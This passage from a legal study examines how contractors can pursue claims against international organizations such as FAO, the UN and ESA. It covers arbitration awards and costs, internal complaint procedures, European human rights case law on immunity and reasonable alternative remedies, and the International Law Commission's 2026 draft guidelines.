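Part of Granuco's claim concerned orders that FAO had placed with another company, ARD (Unifert), and had cancelled at about the same time. ARD had accepted the cancellation and apologized, but Granuco said ARD had already transferred the orders to it. The arbitrators held that they had no jurisdiction over these orders, because ARD needed FAO's written consent to transfer them and FAO had heard of the arrangement only three months after the cancellation. Groupement Fougerolle had a similar problem with its subcontractors' claims against CERN.

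Granuco also had three main arguments about its own order:

- **Delay.** FAO had told it in September 2002 not to ship without an Iraqi import permit, which Granuco treated as permission to deliver late. The arbitrators found that it had been in default since March 2002. Once it had the permit in October, it again had to deliver in full.
- **Force majeure.** The European Union had banned exports of processed animal protein, so Granuco had to move production from Spain to Brazil. The arbitrators accepted that the ban was unforeseen and beyond its control. But Granuco did not tell FAO about the difficulty until June 2002, and first called it force majeure at the hearing. As Unilex's *Granuco S.A.L. v. The Food and Agricultural Organization of the United Nations* explains, the arbitrators also reasoned that the company could have supplied the feed from Brazil.
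- **Corruption.** Granuco alleged that FAO officials had cancelled the order because its manager refused to pay them bribes. The arbitrators found no evidence of this.

Granuco won only on the late invoices. FAO had been entitled to reject the second shipment, but the arbitrators thought that once it decided to pay, it should bear some of the costs of the delay, including storage. On 30 April 2009, they awarded Granuco €45,054.90, 40 per cent of the €112,637.26 it had asked for, with simple interest at 8 per cent a year from August 2003.

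The Oil-for-Food Programme had ended in November 2003, and FAO was supposed to return unused money to the UN. FAO kept some back in case Granuco won, and the UN pressed it hard to release the money. FAO asked the UN to promise to cover any claims, but the UN refused. FAO suspected that Granuco knew about the UN's pressure and was hoping for a settlement.

Even if FAO was right about why Granuco delayed, the delay was risky because FAO would have had to find another way to pay an award if it had returned all the money. A contractor with a claim against a programme that is closing is probably better off notifying the organization early and in detail, so that the organization has a reason to set money aside.

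### Money and reinstatement

In cases with public outcomes, arbitrators have awarded money or dismissed the claim. None seems to have ordered an organization to take back a terminated contractor. Arbitrators might have done so in a confidential award, but the known cases suggest this would be rare.

Neither Equipe '90 nor Granuco appears to have asked for its contract to be reinstated. Equipe '90 asked the arbitrators only for money and a declaration that it had not defaulted. By the time they decided, its contract would have expired eleven months earlier, and another company was maintaining the building. When Granuco received its award, the programme that needed the feed had been closed for more than five years.

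Reinstatement would therefore have been pointless in both cases, even if the arbitrators had the power to order it. A contractor that mainly wants to keep its work would need an urgent order, because there may be no contract left to restore by the time of the final award.

Money can replace a feed supplier's lost profit on an order, but it may not help much if a company that depends on one customer has already dismissed its specialists. Equipe '90 also received nothing for damage to its reputation, and Granuco's claim for such damage failed.

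### Whether arbitration costs too much

In *Equipe '90*, the arbitrators' fees and expenses came to 339 million lire, almost as much as the 375 million they awarded. FAO paid two-thirds of these costs and 30 million lire towards the company's lawyer. Equipe '90 paid the remaining 113 million, which left it with 262 million lire plus interest, minus any legal fees beyond FAO's contribution. It also had to deposit 105 million lire near the start of the case.

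Granuco did much worse. The arbitrators split the €135,000 cost of the arbitration equally between the parties, and each side paid its own lawyers. Granuco was due about €65,700, including interest up to the date of the award, but its share of the arbitration costs was €67,500, so it lost money even before paying its lawyers.

Italy's state legal service defended FAO in *Equipe '90* at the low rates it charges Italian public bodies, and it appointed FAO's arbitrator. The tribunal chose the service's offices as the place of arbitration. Equipe '90 objected unsuccessfully to the service representing FAO.

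Arbitration costs would be a serious obstacle to a small claim. A supplier that claimed €60,000 and had to pay half the cost of a tribunal like Granuco's would lose money even if it won in full. A sole arbitrator is cheaper, and the UN has used one in some cases. Under the UNCITRAL Rules, the loser should normally pay the costs, but the arbitrators may divide them differently, as they did in both FAO cases.

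Oyarzábal objects to relying on arbitration partly because of its cost, and governments and organizations broadly agree that it is expensive. Austria told the Commission that such arbitrations hardly ever happen because they cost so much. The UN's trade and development body called arbitration "very costly and time consuming", and UNOPS also said it tries to avoid the costs.

The organizations mostly treat the expense of arbitration as a reason to settle. De Serpa Soares calls arbitration a last resort, to be used only when reasonable efforts to settle amicably have failed. FAO added that arbitration is unpredictable, because the arbitrators chosen by each side might act as that side's representatives and the tribunal's president might look for a compromise instead of applying the law strictly.

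After *Equipe '90*, FAO proposed requiring conciliation before arbitration, setting time limits for claims, excluding punitive damages and limiting interest. Inexpensive conciliation would help both sides, but the other changes would mainly protect FAO. The draft time limit was also badly worded, requiring parties to request conciliation "not less than six months" after the contract ended, when FAO presumably meant not more than six.

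Settlement is a reasonable way to avoid spending more on a dispute than it is worth. But both sides negotiate with the cost of arbitration in mind, and an organization with its own legal office can usually bear that cost more easily than a supplier with unpaid invoices. Cheaper arbitration for small claims would probably lead to fairer settlements and more awards.

FAO prefers to settle disputes, but it settled neither case. The president of the *Equipe '90* tribunal urged it to settle, but FAO replied that its Director-General could not settle a dispute connected with suspected fraud by a senior official. In *Granuco*, FAO said that the corruption allegations had limited or eliminated any possibility of a settlement, even though its own investigators had found them baseless. An organization that answers to auditors and member states may find it easier to justify paying an award than agreeing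 to a settlement.

The two cases are poor guides to what an ordinary contractor could recover, because one company had taken money for work it had not done and the other had delivered less than a third of its order. A contractor that performed well and lost its contract to a budget cut would probably have a stronger claim for its unpaid work. The organization could also settle with it more easily, so the result would probably never become public.

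## Complaint procedures inside the organization

A contractor that cannot afford arbitration may look for a cheaper way to complain inside the organization. Large organizations often have several complaint procedures, but most are meant for losing bidders, staff or firms accused of fraud. Few are open to a company whose contract has ended early.

| Procedure | Who may use it | Who decides | What it can grant | Does it cover a terminated contract? |
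|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Award Review Board | Losing bidders | A senior UN official, on the board's advice | Up to $50,000 in costs, or a shorter contract for the winner | No |
| ESA Procurement Review Board | Companies with a direct interest in a tender | Experts from outside ESA | Up to €120,000 in costs | No |
| ESA industrial ombuds | Companies that bid or work for ESA | Usually nobody, because the ombuds mediate | A voluntary settlement | Yes, informally |
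| Development banks' sanctions boards | Firms the bank accuses of misconduct | Board members | Dismissal of the accusation, or a penalty | Only the alleged misconduct |
| Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO) | Staff, and contractors whose ILO contract names the tribunal | Judges | A final judgment | Yes, if the contract says so |

### The UN Award Review Board

Under the United Nations' 2020 Procurement Manual, the Award Review Board considers only complaints about how officials evaluated a losing bid. A terminated contractor therefore cannot complain to the board unless the UN tenders the work again and rejects its bid.

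Suppose the UN ends the network company's contract, invites bids for a new five-year contract worth $12 million, and chooses a competitor. The company receives a "letter of regret" and has ten business days to request a debrief, which is a single meeting of about an hour on the strengths and weaknesses of its bid. Officials will not discuss the competitor's bid. The company has ten business days after the meeting to file a challenge.

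The board's registrar decides whether the challenge is eligible, and the company cannot appeal that decision. If the challenge goes ahead, the board advises the Under-Secretary-General for Management Strategy, Policy and Compliance, whose decision is also final.

Even if the company wins, it can recover at most $50,000 of its reasonable costs, about 0.4 per cent of the new contract's value. The UN does not reimburse legal fees. A successful challenge does not suspend the contract, so the competitor keeps working.

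However, the UN may shorten a multi-year contract after a successful challenge, which is probably the most valuable remedy for a former contractor. If the UN cut the new contract from five years to two, the network company could bid again three years sooner, but it would need to keep enough of its specialists until then to make a credible bid.

The company might suspect that the UN ended its contract to give the work to the competitor. It could not argue this before the board, because a challenge may not contain allegations against the winner. Complaints about unethical conduct go to senior officials or the UN's internal investigators instead. The board could therefore find that officials scored every bid correctly and never consider why the UN had needed a new tender.

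The company may not be able to file a challenge. The United Nations' *Complaints Guideline* excludes challenges by companies that did not bid and challenges to tenders in which the UN rejected all the bids. Under the manual, officials may reject every bid and negotiate a contract instead. Read literally, these rules would let the UN give the network contract to a competitor through negotiations that the former contractor could not challenge.

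The procedure also excludes awards of $200,000 or less. According to the United Nations' *Debriefing and Procurement Challenges FAQ*, tenders run by field missions do not qualify for a debrief, which a bidder needs before filing a challenge. This could be a serious gap, since most commercial claims against the UN come from suppliers to peace operations. The manual describes the right to a debrief more broadly, so a mission supplier should still ask for one.

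Other UN bodies have their own procedures. *Guidelines to submit a procurement protest*, published on UNGM, the supplier portal that UN organizations share, states that companies should complain to the organization that ran the tender and that the rules vary by organization.

### ESA's review board and ombuds

ESA spends about 90 per cent of its budget through procurement. According to ESA's *Procurement review procedure*, its member states decided in 2008 to give companies a way to challenge breaches of the agency's procurement rules. A claimant must have a direct interest in the tender and show that the breach may have caused it a loss.

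The company first submits its claim to the head of ESA's contracts department. If it disagrees with the answer, it can ask an industrial ombud, an independent intermediary between ESA and its suppliers, to make a recommendation. The head of contracts then decides again. The company can go to the Procurement Review Board only after this second decision.

The board has six members from outside the agency. ESA's director general, industry, and the chair of ESA's Industrial Policy Committee each propose two. Three members normally hear each case, according to the University of Birmingham's *Professor Trybus new Chairman of the ESA Procurement Review Board*. Their decision can bind ESA to pay compensation, but only for the costs of preparing the tender and making the complaint, up to €120,000.

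If ESA had ended the network contract, the company could have asked the board to examine the tender for the replacement contract, but not the termination. The ombuds would probably have been more useful. Their formal review role covers only the period before a contract, but ESA also allows them to sit on dispute adjudication boards, which try to settle disagreements between the agency and its contractors.

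According to ESA's *Ombuds FAQ's*, companies send the ombuds about ten informal requests a year and one formal request every three years. Common subjects include late payment, the amount due, and the treatment of licences and intellectual property. Mediation is free, and the parties settle most issues within three to six months.

A software supplier with a complaint like OSS Nokalva's could try the ombuds before paying for arbitration. ESA could still refuse to settle, since a mediator cannot order it to pay. The supplier should ask ESA to agree in writing to extend any arbitration deadline while mediation continues.

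When ESA buys for the European Union, a losing bidder may have access to a court. ESA ran a tender for satellites in Galileo, the EU's navigation system, but the European Commission made the award decision (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023). The German manufacturer OHB lost and went to court in Luxembourg. The court temporarily suspended the decision in January 2021, then refused in May to keep it suspended (SpaceWatch.Global, 2021).

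That temporary suspension is more than a bidder can get from the UN's board, even if its challenge succeeds. Bidders can also ask the EU's courts for larger sums. In a case the EU General Court (2026) decided in July, Airbus and Marlink sought compensation from the European Defence Agency for losing the chance to win a satellite communications contract.

### Sanctions boards at the development banks

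The World Bank has penalized firms for corruption in its procurement since 1996. Its investigators collect the evidence, and a bank official reviews it. A firm that contests the case can take it to a sanctions board, whose members come from outside the bank, and has to defend itself there against the bank's accusations.

The board may clear the firm, reprimand it or exclude it from future work (debarment). It cannot award the firm compensation for a terminated contract. Many cases involve firms that work for governments on projects the bank finances, rather than the bank's own suppliers.

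Debarment can cost a firm much more than the original contract. Reinisch describes a 2010 agreement under which the World Bank Group and the main African, Asian, European and inter-American development banks enforce each other's debarments for fraud, corruption, coercion and collusion. The agreement generally covers public debarments of more than one year.

Suppose a development bank found that the network company had charged for maintenance it never did, as Equipe '90 had charged FAO. A two-year debarment could stop the company from winning work financed by any of the five banks. The finding would probably also help the bank defend the termination in arbitration, though the arbitrators could judge the evidence for themselves. If the board cleared the company, the bank would not have to restore the contract.

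The UN may terminate a company's contract and remove the company from the list of registered vendors if it does not cooperate fully with an investigation. The UN cannot award a contract to a vendor under sanction, so the company may then be unable to compete for its old work.

### The ILO Administrative Tribunal

Staff tribunals are much closer to courts. The League of Nations established one in 1927, and the ILO, the UN agency for labour standards, took it over in 1946. The ILO (2015) explained that its officials need the tribunal because immunity prevents them from taking employment disputes to national courts.

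Article II, paragraph 1 of the *Statute of the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization* (ILO) covers complaints from ILO officials about their terms of appointment and the staff rules. Paragraph 4 covers disputes under any contract to which the ILO is a party, if the contract gives the tribunal jurisdiction.

Paragraph 4 does not mention employment, so the ILO could name the tribunal in a contract for computer services. A terminated contractor could then take its claim to sitting judges and would not need an appointing authority. The tribunal's judgments are final and cannot be appealed, but the contractor would still depend on the ILO to pay voluntarily.

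A contractor's agreement might not include a clause giving the administrative tribunal jurisdiction. Fischer, in a University of Vienna seminar paper, treats paragraph 4 as a choice-of-forum provision, so the tribunal's power depends on what the parties agreed. The paper also describes administrative tribunals as bodies created to settle employment disputes. A supplier with a complicated claim for lost profit might reasonably prefer commercial arbitrators.

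Paragraph 4 also applies only to the ILO's own contracts. Other organizations have accepted the tribunal for their staff, but that does not let their suppliers use it. The network company could not bring a claim to the tribunal over a contract with the UN.

### Why the contractor's employees cannot use the staff tribunal

Some of the network company's technicians might work in the organization's offices for years, alongside its own staff. If they lose their jobs when the contract ends, they normally cannot complain to the staff tribunal, because their employment contracts are with the network company and the organization never appointed them.

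ESA's staff rules apply to people appointed under its founding convention. They do not cover personnel under local labour law, and they cover experts and consultants only where the rules or terms for those workers provide for it. The ILO's training centre in Turin describes a supplier as an "independent contractor" in its terms (ITCILO, 2024), which helps an organization argue that it did not employ the supplier's workers.

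The technicians can still sue the network company in a national court. The company may have to pay their severance long before it recovers anything from the organization. The technicians could argue that the organization was their real employer, as workers hired out to ESA did in *Waite and Kennedy*, but then they too would face the obstacle of immunity.

### How independent these bodies are

ESA says its procedure aims to ensure "full respect" for a company's right to an effective remedy and a fair hearing. The people who decide complaints have included three law professors, a barrister and the chair of an association of small space companies. A losing bidder therefore gets a decision that binds the agency from people who do not work for it.

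ESA's member states still have considerable influence over the board. Their representatives on the Council appoint all six members, choosing only two from industry's proposals. But the low limit on compensation seems a bigger weakness. ESA would owe the same maximum amount whether a breach made a bidder lose a €100 million contract or a small study.

The UN has a weaker case for calling its procedure independent. It created the Award Review Board after the Secretary-General recommended an "independent review mechanism" for contract awards, and it hires consultants to examine challenges. The official who decides these challenges works in a different department from the Procurement Division. But both departments answer to the Secretary-General, and the official may reject the board's advice.

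UNCITRAL, the UN's own trade law commission, has considered stronger protection for bidders in national procurement. In a draft guide to its model procurement law, it suggested that a state could let an independent body or a court hear an appeal. The UN could create an independent appeals panel for its own tenders without letting national courts interfere.

An advisory body's recommendations are of little use to a claimant if the organization ignores them. The UN mission in Kosovo created a Human Rights Advisory Panel in 2006. In its final report, which Reinisch quotes, the panel complained that the mission had not followed any of its recommendations. The Award Review Board is also only advisory, but it may have much more success because human rights complaints are more politically sensitive than most bids.

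The UN's claims boards for peacekeeping missions are less independent still. They consider claims from people whom a mission has injured or whose property it has damaged. The boards consist only of UN staff and do not publish their recommendations. The UN's model agreement with host states provides for a separate commission, with one member chosen by the host government, but the UN has never established one.

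Other organizations have gradually made their internal bodies more independent. Reinisch finds that the development banks have done so to varying degrees in their sanctions procedures. INTERPOL set up a supervisory board for its police files in 1982, made its successor an independent body in 2008, and gave it a detailed statute in 2016. None of these changes required the organizations to accept lawsuits in national courts.

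Henquet proposes a permanent system outside the UN for private-law claims against it. The UN Secretariat decides whether a claim is a private-law one, which critics say makes it a judge in its own case. A contractor's claim for payment seldom raises that problem, so Henquet's proposals for arbitration would help contractors more.

The system would operate under the Permanent Court of Arbitration. One arbitrator would normally hear each case, using a faster procedure where appropriate. A standing appeals tribunal could annul awards on limited grounds, and a new treaty would require national courts not to interfere. A contractor in Groupement Fougerolle's position could then challenge an award before that tribunal while the organization kept its immunity.

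The proposal needs a General Assembly resolution and enough states willing to join the treaty. Henquet acknowledges that organizations seem reluctant to create new remedies. A contractor can get some of the benefits without the resolution or treaty by negotiating for a sole arbitrator and UNCITRAL's expedited rules, which have been available since 2021. These terms would make a small claim cheaper to bring, but they include no appeal.

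## The right of access to a court and the test of a reasonable alternative

A claimant who cannot sue an international organization may argue that the state violates human rights law when its courts refuse to hear the case. In Europe this argument relies on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which entitles everyone to have a tribunal decide disputes about their civil rights and obligations. Companies and individuals can both invoke it, and it normally covers claims about contracts and jobs.

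The Convention binds states, and ESA and the UN are not parties to it. A claimant who loses on immunity in a German court can therefore complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg only against Germany. Winning there would not make the organization pay, although Germany might owe compensation. The Convention is more useful to the claimant earlier, in the national court, where a judge who wants to comply with Article 6 asks whether the claimant has another reasonable way to pursue the claim.

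National judges took that question from the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999). According to the book chapter *Beer and Regan v Germany and Waite and Kennedy v Germany* (2016), this judgment and its companion were the first in which an international human rights court dealt with the conflict between immunity and access to a court.

### Two programmers at ESA

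Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, both British, began working at ESA's operations centre in Darmstadt, Germany, in 1977. SPM, a British company, employed them and placed them with the agency. CDP, a Dublin company, took over their contracts in 1979. In 1982 the two men set up their own company to supply their services to CDP, and they later replaced it with another in Jersey. A firm associated with ESA became part of the contractual arrangements in 1984. Their work at the centre stayed the same throughout.

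In October 1990 CDP told the programmers that the arrangement would end on 31 December, when their contracts expired. They sued ESA in the Darmstadt labour court under a German statute on temporary staff. Under the statute, a firm that hires out workers commercially needs an official permit. If it has none, its contract with the worker is void, and the worker is treated as an employee of the business where he works. The programmers argued that they had therefore become ESA's employees and that CDP could not end their jobs.

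ESA claimed immunity. The programmers replied that ESA's predecessor had agreed in the 1960s to let German courts hear staff disputes that its own appeals board could not. The first two labour courts held that ESA was a new organization and not bound by that promise. The Federal Labour Court thought the promise would not have helped the programmers anyway, because an outside firm had employed them. In 1994 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to take the case.

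The programmers had also asked the British and German governments to support a waiver of immunity in ESA's Council, which has a treaty duty to waive it in some cases. The British authorities did not reply, and the German foreign ministry referred them to ESA's Appeals Board. In December 1992 the Council decided not to waive immunity.

### How the court reasoned

The programmers had argued about immunity at three levels of the German courts, but no judge had considered whether they were ESA employees. The Strasbourg court therefore had to decide whether a hearing on the preliminary question of immunity was enough to satisfy the right of access to a court.

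The court began from the rule that the right of access to a court is not absolute. A state may limit the right if the limit has a legitimate aim, is proportionate to that aim, and leaves the essence of the right intact. The court readily accepted that protecting organizations from interference by individual governments was a legitimate aim.

Proportionality was harder to decide. The programmers said that ESA could have functioned properly without immunity in their case. Germany answered that organizations need uniform internal rules and cannot adapt to the labour law of every member state. It also argued that Article 6 requires a judicial body, but not necessarily a national court.

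The judges accepted part of each argument. They held that states cannot escape their human rights duties by giving powers and immunities to an organization, because the Convention protects rights that are "practical and effective" and not merely theoretical. A "material factor" was therefore whether the programmers had "reasonable alternative means" to protect their rights, and the court found that they did.

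The court added that the proportionality test could not be used to force an organization into national litigation about working conditions under national labour law, because this would disrupt organizations and discourage international cooperation. On 18 February 1999, all seventeen judges agreed that Germany had not violated Article 6.

The point about labour law is weaker against a supplier, because ESA agrees to the governing law in each of its contracts but does not choose which labour statutes a member state passes. A judge who applied the governing law to an unpaid invoice would be holding ESA to a law it had accepted. However, suppliers usually have a more obvious alternative to court than the programmers did, because their contracts provide for arbitration.

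### The alternatives the court counted

The court noted that ESA's treaty provides for several ways to settle private-law disputes. For the programmers, it relied on two possibilities.

One alternative was ESA's Appeals Board, which hears staff complaints and can cancel a decision or order compensation. The programmers claimed to be staff, so the court said they "could and should" have gone there. The board had the power to decide its own jurisdiction, including whether the two men were in substance "staff members".

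The other was a claim for damages against the firms that had hired them out. German law allowed this unless the worker had known why the contract was void. The court thought such claims generally had reasonable prospects, and that a judge hearing one could clarify who the real employer was.

Neither alternative was certain to work. The Appeals Board might have refused to hear the programmers because outside firms employed them, and the court did not consider how likely that was. It also discussed the damages claim in general terms, without working out whether two men who had supplied their services through their own company could win one. Even a successful claim would have brought them money from a labour supplier, not the recognition as permanent employees of ESA that they wanted.

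The European Commission of Human Rights, which at the time gave a first opinion on applications before they reached the court, had found no violation in the case by seventeen votes to fifteen. One dissenting member reasoned that immunity exists only to spare organizations from litigating unwillingly in national courts. On that view, immunity does not justify removing a dispute from judicial review altogether, and the harm to the programmers was out of proportion to the aim.

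The dissent identifies the weakest part of the judgment. If the purpose of an alternative is to have someone independent decide the claim, a court should at least check that this would happen. But the programmers made their case harder by never applying to the Appeals Board. A refusal would have shown that the board was not available to them, and the court would have had to rely on the damages claim alone.

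The same lesson applies to the network company's technicians, and to the company itself if it has a complaint procedure that might cover its claim. Applying and receiving a written refusal costs little compared with a lawsuit, and the refusal gives a judge evidence that the procedure was not really available.

In *Beer and Regan v. Germany*, a German and a British claimant had a very similar dispute with ESA under German labour law. The European Court of Human Rights heard the two cases together in November 1998 and reached the same result in both.

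### Whether an alternative is required

Lawyers have disagreed ever since about what "a material factor" means. On a strict reading, a state may grant immunity only if the claimant has a reasonable alternative, but on a looser one the alternative is just one consideration among several, so immunity can be proportionate without it.

The court's own test gives good support to the strict reading, because if no court or tribunal will hear a claim, it is hard to see what remains of the essence of the right. The looser reading fits the wording better, since a factor is not normally a condition. It also avoids putting a host state in an impossible position. The state has promised the organization immunity in one treaty and everyone access to a court in another, and it may have no power to make the organization set up a tribunal.

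The Strasbourg court chose the looser reading in *Stichting Mothers of Srebrenica v. Netherlands* (2013). Dutch troops were guarding Srebrenica as a "safe area" for the UN when Bosnian Serb forces captured it in July 1995 and killed men and boys. Relatives of the victims sued the Netherlands and the UN in The Hague. The Dutch courts upheld the UN's immunity, and the relatives complained to Strasbourg.

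The court acknowledged that the relatives had no alternative procedure against the UN, but still declared their complaint inadmissible. It held that the lack of an alternative does not automatically make immunity a violation, and that *Waite and Kennedy* had not set such an absolute rule. It drew support from a 2012 judgment in which the International Court of Justice had rejected a similar argument about state immunity. It also found that the Netherlands was not responsible for the UN's failure to provide a procedure.

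The type of claim mattered a great deal to the judges, who regarded the case as fundamentally different from the programmers' dispute with ESA. The Security Council had authorized the Srebrenica mission under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which gives the Council powers to deal with threats to peace. The judges thought that letting national courts rule on such a mission would let individual states interfere with the UN's central task.

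A contractor can use that distinction. Running a computer network is not a military operation, and a court awarding unpaid fees would not be reviewing the Security Council's decisions. The UN could answer that the court's statement about alternatives was general, and that Article 103 of the Charter gives member states' obligations under the Charter priority over those under other treaties. ESA and most other organizations have no equivalent of Article 103, so the strict reading should be easier to apply to them. National judges considered suppliers' claims in *Entico v. UNESCO* and *Supreme v. SHAPE*.

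The Srebrenica relatives' case against the Dutch state continued, and in 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the state liable for a tenth of the losses connected with about 350 of the victims. A supplier whose only contract is with the organization will seldom have another defendant to sue.

### An offer of arbitration can be enough

An organization with no suitable procedure can sometimes create one after the dispute has started, as the European Patent Office did in *Klausecker v. Germany* (2015).

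Klausecker, who had a severe physical disability, applied to become a patent examiner at the European Patent Office in Munich. The Office turned him down on medical grounds. It rejected his internal appeal because he was not a member of staff, and the German Constitutional Court would not take his case. He then complained to the ILO's Administrative Tribunal, which found that it had no jurisdiction over job applicants. But the tribunal was troubled by the result and urged the Office to waive its immunity or agree to arbitration.

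The Office offered arbitration, and Klausecker refused it. The Strasbourg court held that the offer had given him a reasonable alternative, so Germany could grant the Office immunity without violating Article 6.

This decision gives an organization a fairly easy way to defend its immunity. If a contractor sues and the contract has no arbitration clause, the organization can make an offer of arbitration before the judge rules. A contractor who refuses needs a concrete objection to the terms, for example that the organization would choose all the arbitrators, and a preference for going to court is probably not enough.

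*Klausecker* also helps contractors, because its reasoning suggests that refusing to arbitrate weakens an organization's claim to immunity. UNDP refused to arbitrate with Sadikoglu, who had cleared an Iraqi harbour, but a New York judge still upheld its immunity. A European judge following *Klausecker* would have had no offer of arbitration to rely on. The judge might still have upheld the immunity after *Mothers of Srebrenica*, but would have had to explain why a salvage contract deserved the same treatment as a peacekeeping mission.

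Klausecker's case does not settle whether arbitration is a reasonable alternative when nobody can enforce the award. If rights have to be practical and effective, an unenforceable award seems a doubtful substitute for a judgment. One counterargument, which is certainly correct, is that an alternative does not have to match a national court in every respect. Another is that organizations usually pay, but a contractor would have a strong answer to this if it had evidence that the particular organization had ignored earlier awards.

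### National courts that set immunity aside

The claimants lost in every one of these Strasbourg cases. Some national courts have been considerably stricter, mostly in employment disputes.

The African Development Bank dismissed an employee called Degboe in the 1990s, when it had no staff tribunal. It later created one, but the new tribunal could not hear older disputes. In *African Development Bank v. Degboe* (2005), France's Cour de cassation held that the bank could not rely on its immunity, because it had no tribunal for such cases at the time. The court reasoned that leaving someone without any judge was a denial of justice. This gave French courts jurisdiction if the dispute had a link with France, and Degboe's French nationality was a sufficient link.

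*Siedler v. Western European Union* went further, because the organization did have an internal appeals commission. The Western European Union was a defence organization with its secretariat in Brussels, and Siedler, a former employee, wanted more compensation for dismissal. In 2003 the Brussels labour court of appeal examined how the commission worked. Member governments appointed its members for only two years, and a claimant could not challenge a member for bias. The commission held no public hearings, and there was no guarantee that its decisions would be published or enforceable.

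The Belgian judges concluded that this procedure did not provide a fair trial and refused to grant immunity. Belgium's Court of Cassation upheld that refusal in December 2009. On the same day, it upheld a similar ruling about immunity from execution in *Lutchmaya*, where a former employee of the secretariat of the African, Caribbean and Pacific states wanted to collect on a judgment.

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has set a lower standard. In *Gasparini v. Italy and Belgium* (2009), a NATO employee complained that NATO's appeals board did not hear cases in public and was not impartial. The court asked only whether the protection was manifestly deficient, and decided that it was not. A court in Brussels could therefore reject much the same procedure that the Strasbourg court would accept.

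Organizations can fairly object that a body with offices in thirty countries cannot design a tribunal that satisfies the courts of all thirty, and that a court that refuses immunity may put its own government in breach of a treaty. But under the Belgian approach, judges examine whether the procedure is independent, which matters to a claimant. If judges ask only whether a procedure exists, an organization has little reason to make it independent.

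A proper arbitration would be much less likely to have several of the defects found in *Siedler*. The contractor helps choose the arbitrators and can challenge a biased one. Hearings are usually private, but both sides agreed to that in the contract. Enforcement would still be a problem. The UN's Award Review Board, which can only advise, would do much worse on the Belgian test.

### Outside Europe

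Most states are not bound by the European Convention, but more than 170 have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which also protects the right to a fair hearing. The UN Human Rights Committee monitors compliance with the Covenant and issues views on individual complaints. Those views carry weight but do not bind states as a court judgment would.

The Human Rights Committee took up the European test in *M.L.D. v. Philippines*. According to a later summary by the International Law Commission's drafting committee, the Human Rights Committee considered that organizations have to provide reasonable alternative means of settling labour disputes with their staff, and that these means must offer fair trial guarantees and must not amount to arbitrariness or a denial of justice.

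A contractor can cite *M.L.D.* to show that the test is no longer only European. But the case concerned labour disputes, where the employee often has little say over the forum. The committee also accepts complaints only from individuals, so the network company could not bring one even if its contract had ended in the same circumstances.

### The 2026 draft guidelines

The test also appears in the draft guidelines that the full International Law Commission adopted on first reading in May 2026. The Commission adopted the commentaries to all twelve guidelines on 23 July (International Law Commission, *Daily Bulletin*, 2026) and issued the final version of its annual report on 14 September (International Law Commission, 2026). Governments began debating the report in the General Assembly's legal committee on 26 October (Sixth Committee, *Report of the International Law Commission*, 2026). The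 guidelines can still change before a second reading.

Five of the guidelines matter to contractors.

| Guideline | Subject | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Choosing a procedure | The two sides should settle disputes in good faith by suitable means, with regard to any disparity between them |
| 9 | Immunity | States are to respect the immunity of organizations, which protects their independent and effective functioning |
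| 10 | Duties of organizations | Organizations are to try to settle disputes and to provide appropriate ways of doing so |
| 11 | Access to justice | Claimants need wider access to courts or to reasonable alternatives, which must be effective |
| 12 | Standards for tribunals | Courts, arbitrators and similar bodies must meet rule-of-law and human rights requirements |

### "Is to be respected"

Reinisch had proposed in his draft that the jurisdictional immunity of organizations "should be respected". Rolf Einar Fife, who chaired the drafting committee, described a long argument over the verb. Several members wanted "shall", because treaties already oblige states to respect immunity and "should" might suggest that they have a choice. Others pointed out that guidelines are only recommendations. The committee settled on "is to be respected", which it considered stronger than "should".

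The committee also deleted the word "jurisdictional", so that guideline 9 covers immunity from enforcement as well. This change could matter more to a contractor with an unpaid award, because a state that follows the guideline would protect an organization's bank accounts as well as protect it from lawsuits.

Guideline 9 mentions the purpose of immunity, in words the drafters took partly from a recent advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice. A contractor might argue that the guideline does not cover an ordinary purchase, because such a purchase has nothing to do with an organization's independence. Some drafters worried about this argument, and Fife told the Commission that the commentary would warn against reading the guideline too restrictively.

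### "Shall make provision for appropriate modes"

Guideline 10 is new. Under guideline 9, states should respect immunity, and the drafters added guideline 10 for balance, to set out what organizations should do in return. Its first sentence uses "endeavour" because the committee did not want to suggest that an organization must succeed in settling every dispute. The second sentence states that organizations "shall make provision for appropriate modes of dispute settlement".

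The drafters took most of that wording, including "shall", from section 29 of the UN's immunity treaty. Fife described the requirement as an obligation of conduct, not of result. An organization that puts a workable arbitration clause in its contracts has probably met it, even if some disputes remain unresolved.

Guideline 10 covers disputes beyond private law, unlike section 29. It follows newer treaties in this respect, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization's headquarters agreement with Canada. The wider scope changes little for a supplier, but it could help people like the Haitian cholera victims.

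The third sentence of guideline 10 links these procedures to access to justice, and guideline 11 sets out what access requires. The drafters treated "reasonable alternative means" as an established term from *Waite and Kennedy*, although some questioned what "reasonable" meant. The alternatives may include arbitration and administrative tribunals, and the wording is broad enough to cover an ombudsperson.

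An ombuds service alone would probably not be enough for a disputed invoice. Guideline 11 requires the means to be effective, and Fife explained that when negotiation or mediation fails, access to justice may require a third party and a procedure that eventually leads to a result.

Under these guidelines, states should respect immunity and organizations should provide alternatives, but none of them settles what a judge should do when an organization has failed to provide one. That issue divided the Belgian judges from the Strasbourg court. The drafters specifically avoided suggesting that organizations must waive immunity or let national courts hear claims. In a case like *Siedler*, the organization could cite guideline 9, and the employee could cite guidelines 10 to 12.

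### Oyarzábal's objections

Oyarzábal, who sat on the drafting committee, criticized Reinisch's draft a month before the Commission adopted the guidelines. His proposals show what the Commission might have done differently.

Oyarzábal objected to a guideline that left the parties free to choose how to settle a dispute. Reinisch had copied it from the guideline on disputes between organizations and states. Oyarzábal argued that free choice is meaningful when the two sides are equally strong but otherwise tends to favour the stronger one. Even mediation may take place within an institution that the organization created, and the organization sometimes appoints the members of its own claims boards. He would have removed the guideline, but the drafters kept it and added the phrase about disparity between the parties, which could also cover a large company facing a small organization.

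He wanted to replace Reinisch's text with two plain statements: that states shall respect immunity, and that private parties' right of access to justice shall be respected. He also disliked the reference to the purpose of immunity, because he thought the Commission should not redefine the law on the subject. The adopted text used verbs closer in strength to his, but it kept the reference to purpose.

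Oyarzábal also thought that a single guideline could not suit every claimant. Arbitration makes sense for a company with a commercial dispute but not for a village harmed by a development project. Some other members also wanted separate treatment for different kinds of claim. The drafters preferred one general rule. They added administrative tribunals to the examples, which addressed Oyarzábal's complaint that Reinisch had left them out.

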